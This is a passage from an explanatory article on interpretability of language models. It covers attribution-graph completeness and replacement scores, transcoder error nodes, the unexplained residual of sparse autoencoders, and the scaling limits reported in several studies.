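$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}.$$

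The replacement score follows whole paths back from the output. Every path ends at either a token of the prompt or an error node, and the score is the share of influence that comes from the tokens:

$$\text{replacement}=\frac{\text{influence of tokens}}{\text{influence of tokens}+\text{influence of error nodes}}.$$

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is only $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. A third such step would lower the replacement score to 0.51.

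The table gives values from Ameisen and colleagues for the 18-layer model and from the software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) for two small open models. In a per-layer transcoder, unlike a cross-layer one, each feature contributes to only one layer.

| Model | Type of features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | Cross-layer, 10 million | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 18-layer research model | Per-layer, 10 million | 0.78 | 0.37 |
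| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

The two types of transcoder miss about the same amount at each step, but paths through the per-layer type have more steps. Ameisen and colleagues give average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7. If every step lost the same share, the replacement scores would be about $0.80^{2.3}=0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}=0.40$, close to the reported scores. The higher scores for the open models are not directly comparable because the models and prompts differed.

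A full graph can have millions of arrows, so people usually look at a pruned version. The scores can count everything that pruning removes as error. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.83 with 137, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The decline is gradual partly because pruning removes the least influential nodes first. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses similar scores for a smaller graph, which software produces by keeping the most influential features and grouping them. Only influence from the grouped features counts as explained.

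### What a graph with large error nodes can support

Even a graph with large error nodes can provide evidence that a particular feature contributed to an output. Ameisen and colleagues tested such claims by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contained separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the approximate size but getting the last digit wrong. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature.

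The graph cannot rule out that the model used a piece of information, since that information may be inside an error node. It also cannot show where an influence began if the path leads back to an error node. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not explain how the model had recognized the request.

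Dismissing error nodes as noise is also unsafe. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an earlier study in which Marks and others built similar graphs of how a small model handles grammar. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

Small error nodes do not guarantee a good explanation. A graph could have a completeness of 1 and still leave out the only step of interest, because the scores do not account for anything the method holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B. It did not show how the model knew that B was correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

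In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers at Anthropic judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure, the replacement score and the share of variation that an autoencoder reproduces measure different things, so they are not comparable estimates of a single unexplained fraction.

### Is there a pattern in the residual?

The part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct is called its residual, or dark matter. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regression to predict the residuals of published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B from the original activations. The regression predicted about half of the residual, though the share ranged from 15% to 72%. The size of the residual was easier to predict, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95.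 Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

A missing feature would leave a residual that is easy to predict. In the earlier example, if the unit represented $f_1$ correctly, the residual would be exactly the $f_2$ part of the activation, which is a linear function of it. The predictable half may therefore consist largely of features that a bigger autoencoder could learn. The other half, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, seems to be different:

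- In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the number of units grew, while the predictable part shrank. In some other layers it fell somewhat.
- When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other. Its features were also about five percentage points less interpretable.
- Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part matters too.

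The differences in the second test are small, and the new autoencoders left more than half of each part unexplained. The results support a distinction between the two parts but do not establish what the nonlinear part contains. Engels and colleagues also tried to reduce the nonlinear part. A better method of choosing the active units lowered the total residual by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Features from the preceding components of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear part.

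### Do larger autoencoders or other methods shrink it?

For autoencoders with $n$ units and $k$ active at a time, researchers usually describe the share of unexplained variation by

$$L(n,k)=A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)}+B(k).$$

The first term shrinks as the autoencoder grows, but $B(k)$ remains however many units are added. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, $0.186+2.708\,n^{-0.317}$, where $n$ is the number of units. By this formula, the unexplained share is 31% with 16,000 units and 22% with a million, and it stays above 18.6% at any size.

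*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) studied 844 autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. It found that how much extra units help depends on the shape of the set of activations. If activations lie on a curved surface, a sum of a few straight directions can only approximate it, as flat tiles approximate a dome. In Gemma 2 9B, a measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the differences between layers in how quickly the error fell as units were added, and for 87% when each layer was predicted from the others.

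About five-sixths of the way through the model, the exponent $\alpha$ was within about 0.03 of the 0.18 that OpenAI found for GPT-4. With $\alpha$ between 0.15 and 0.18, doubling the number of units reduces the error by only 10% to 12%.

Curvature, dimension and depth are closely related in a real model, so Zaher and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as units were added, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest autoencoder. Flat surfaces left almost no error. Among the six Gemma layers with enough data to estimate an error floor, the more curved ones had higher floors.

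This evidence does not prove that the floor would persist with unlimited units, and Zaher and colleagues leave the question open. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that curvature alone does not imply a permanent error, since a growing number of directions may approximate a curve ever more closely. Whether the floor is real may not matter much in practice, because the error falls so slowly at the sizes people can afford to train.

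Another approach is to explain the average activation over a whole message, which is simpler than explaining the activation at each token. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an autoencoder on these averages. With 128 active units, it left 9.7% of the average unexplained, while an ordinary autoencoder left 16.2% of single activations unexplained. Its features described the overall properties of a message well. For a wrong answer to a number puzzle, one feature was "incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", which the ordinary autoencoder missed. But the new autoencoder left less unexplained because its task was narrower. When it was applied to single tokens, its error was 180%, worse than predicting zero every time.

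Other researchers decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 method by Bushnaq and others that splits the weights of a small language model into simple components. The number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 even when the researchers allowed up to eight times as many, whereas larger transcoders kept yielding more features. This suggests that the number of components is not just a product of the chosen size. But the method still misses something, because the researchers could find combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically.

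### Knowing how much is missing but not what

Error nodes measure how much of an explanation is missing but don't identify what is missing. If half of the influence behind a refusal comes from error nodes, the missing features could represent anything from punctuation to the possibility that the model is being tested.

Error nodes can still show where an explanation is incomplete. In the malware example, they were on the disguised words, which suggests that the transcoder had failed to represent the unusual spelling. A graph can also show why something is missing. *DifFRACT* (2026), a circuit-tracing method for diffusion models, uses separate nodes for what the learned features failed to reconstruct and for features that it left out to save computation. If the omitted features account for most of what is missing, the user can compute a larger graph, but if reconstruction failures do, the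 transcoder needs improvement.

The amount of error may also be informative, even if nobody can interpret the error itself. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained a classifier to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning from properties of its attribution graphs. The influence of error nodes was one of the classifier's many inputs. A large error node could prompt someone to check the answer, though it would not explain what had gone wrong.

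These replies make error nodes more useful, but they don't show what content is missing. The best hope of finding out is to train more features on the residual, but the results of Engels and colleagues suggest this would work for only part of the residual.

Hedging also makes error nodes too small. In the example with one unit, $f_2$ accounts for 33% of the energy. A unit that represented $f_1$ correctly would leave all 33% in the residual, but the blended unit leaves only 13%. The graph would therefore look more complete even though the feature's label had become less accurate. One could detect this by adding units and checking whether the existing ones change direction, as Chanin and colleagues did with the style-sheet feature. This requires further training, so someone who has only the finished graph cannot do it.
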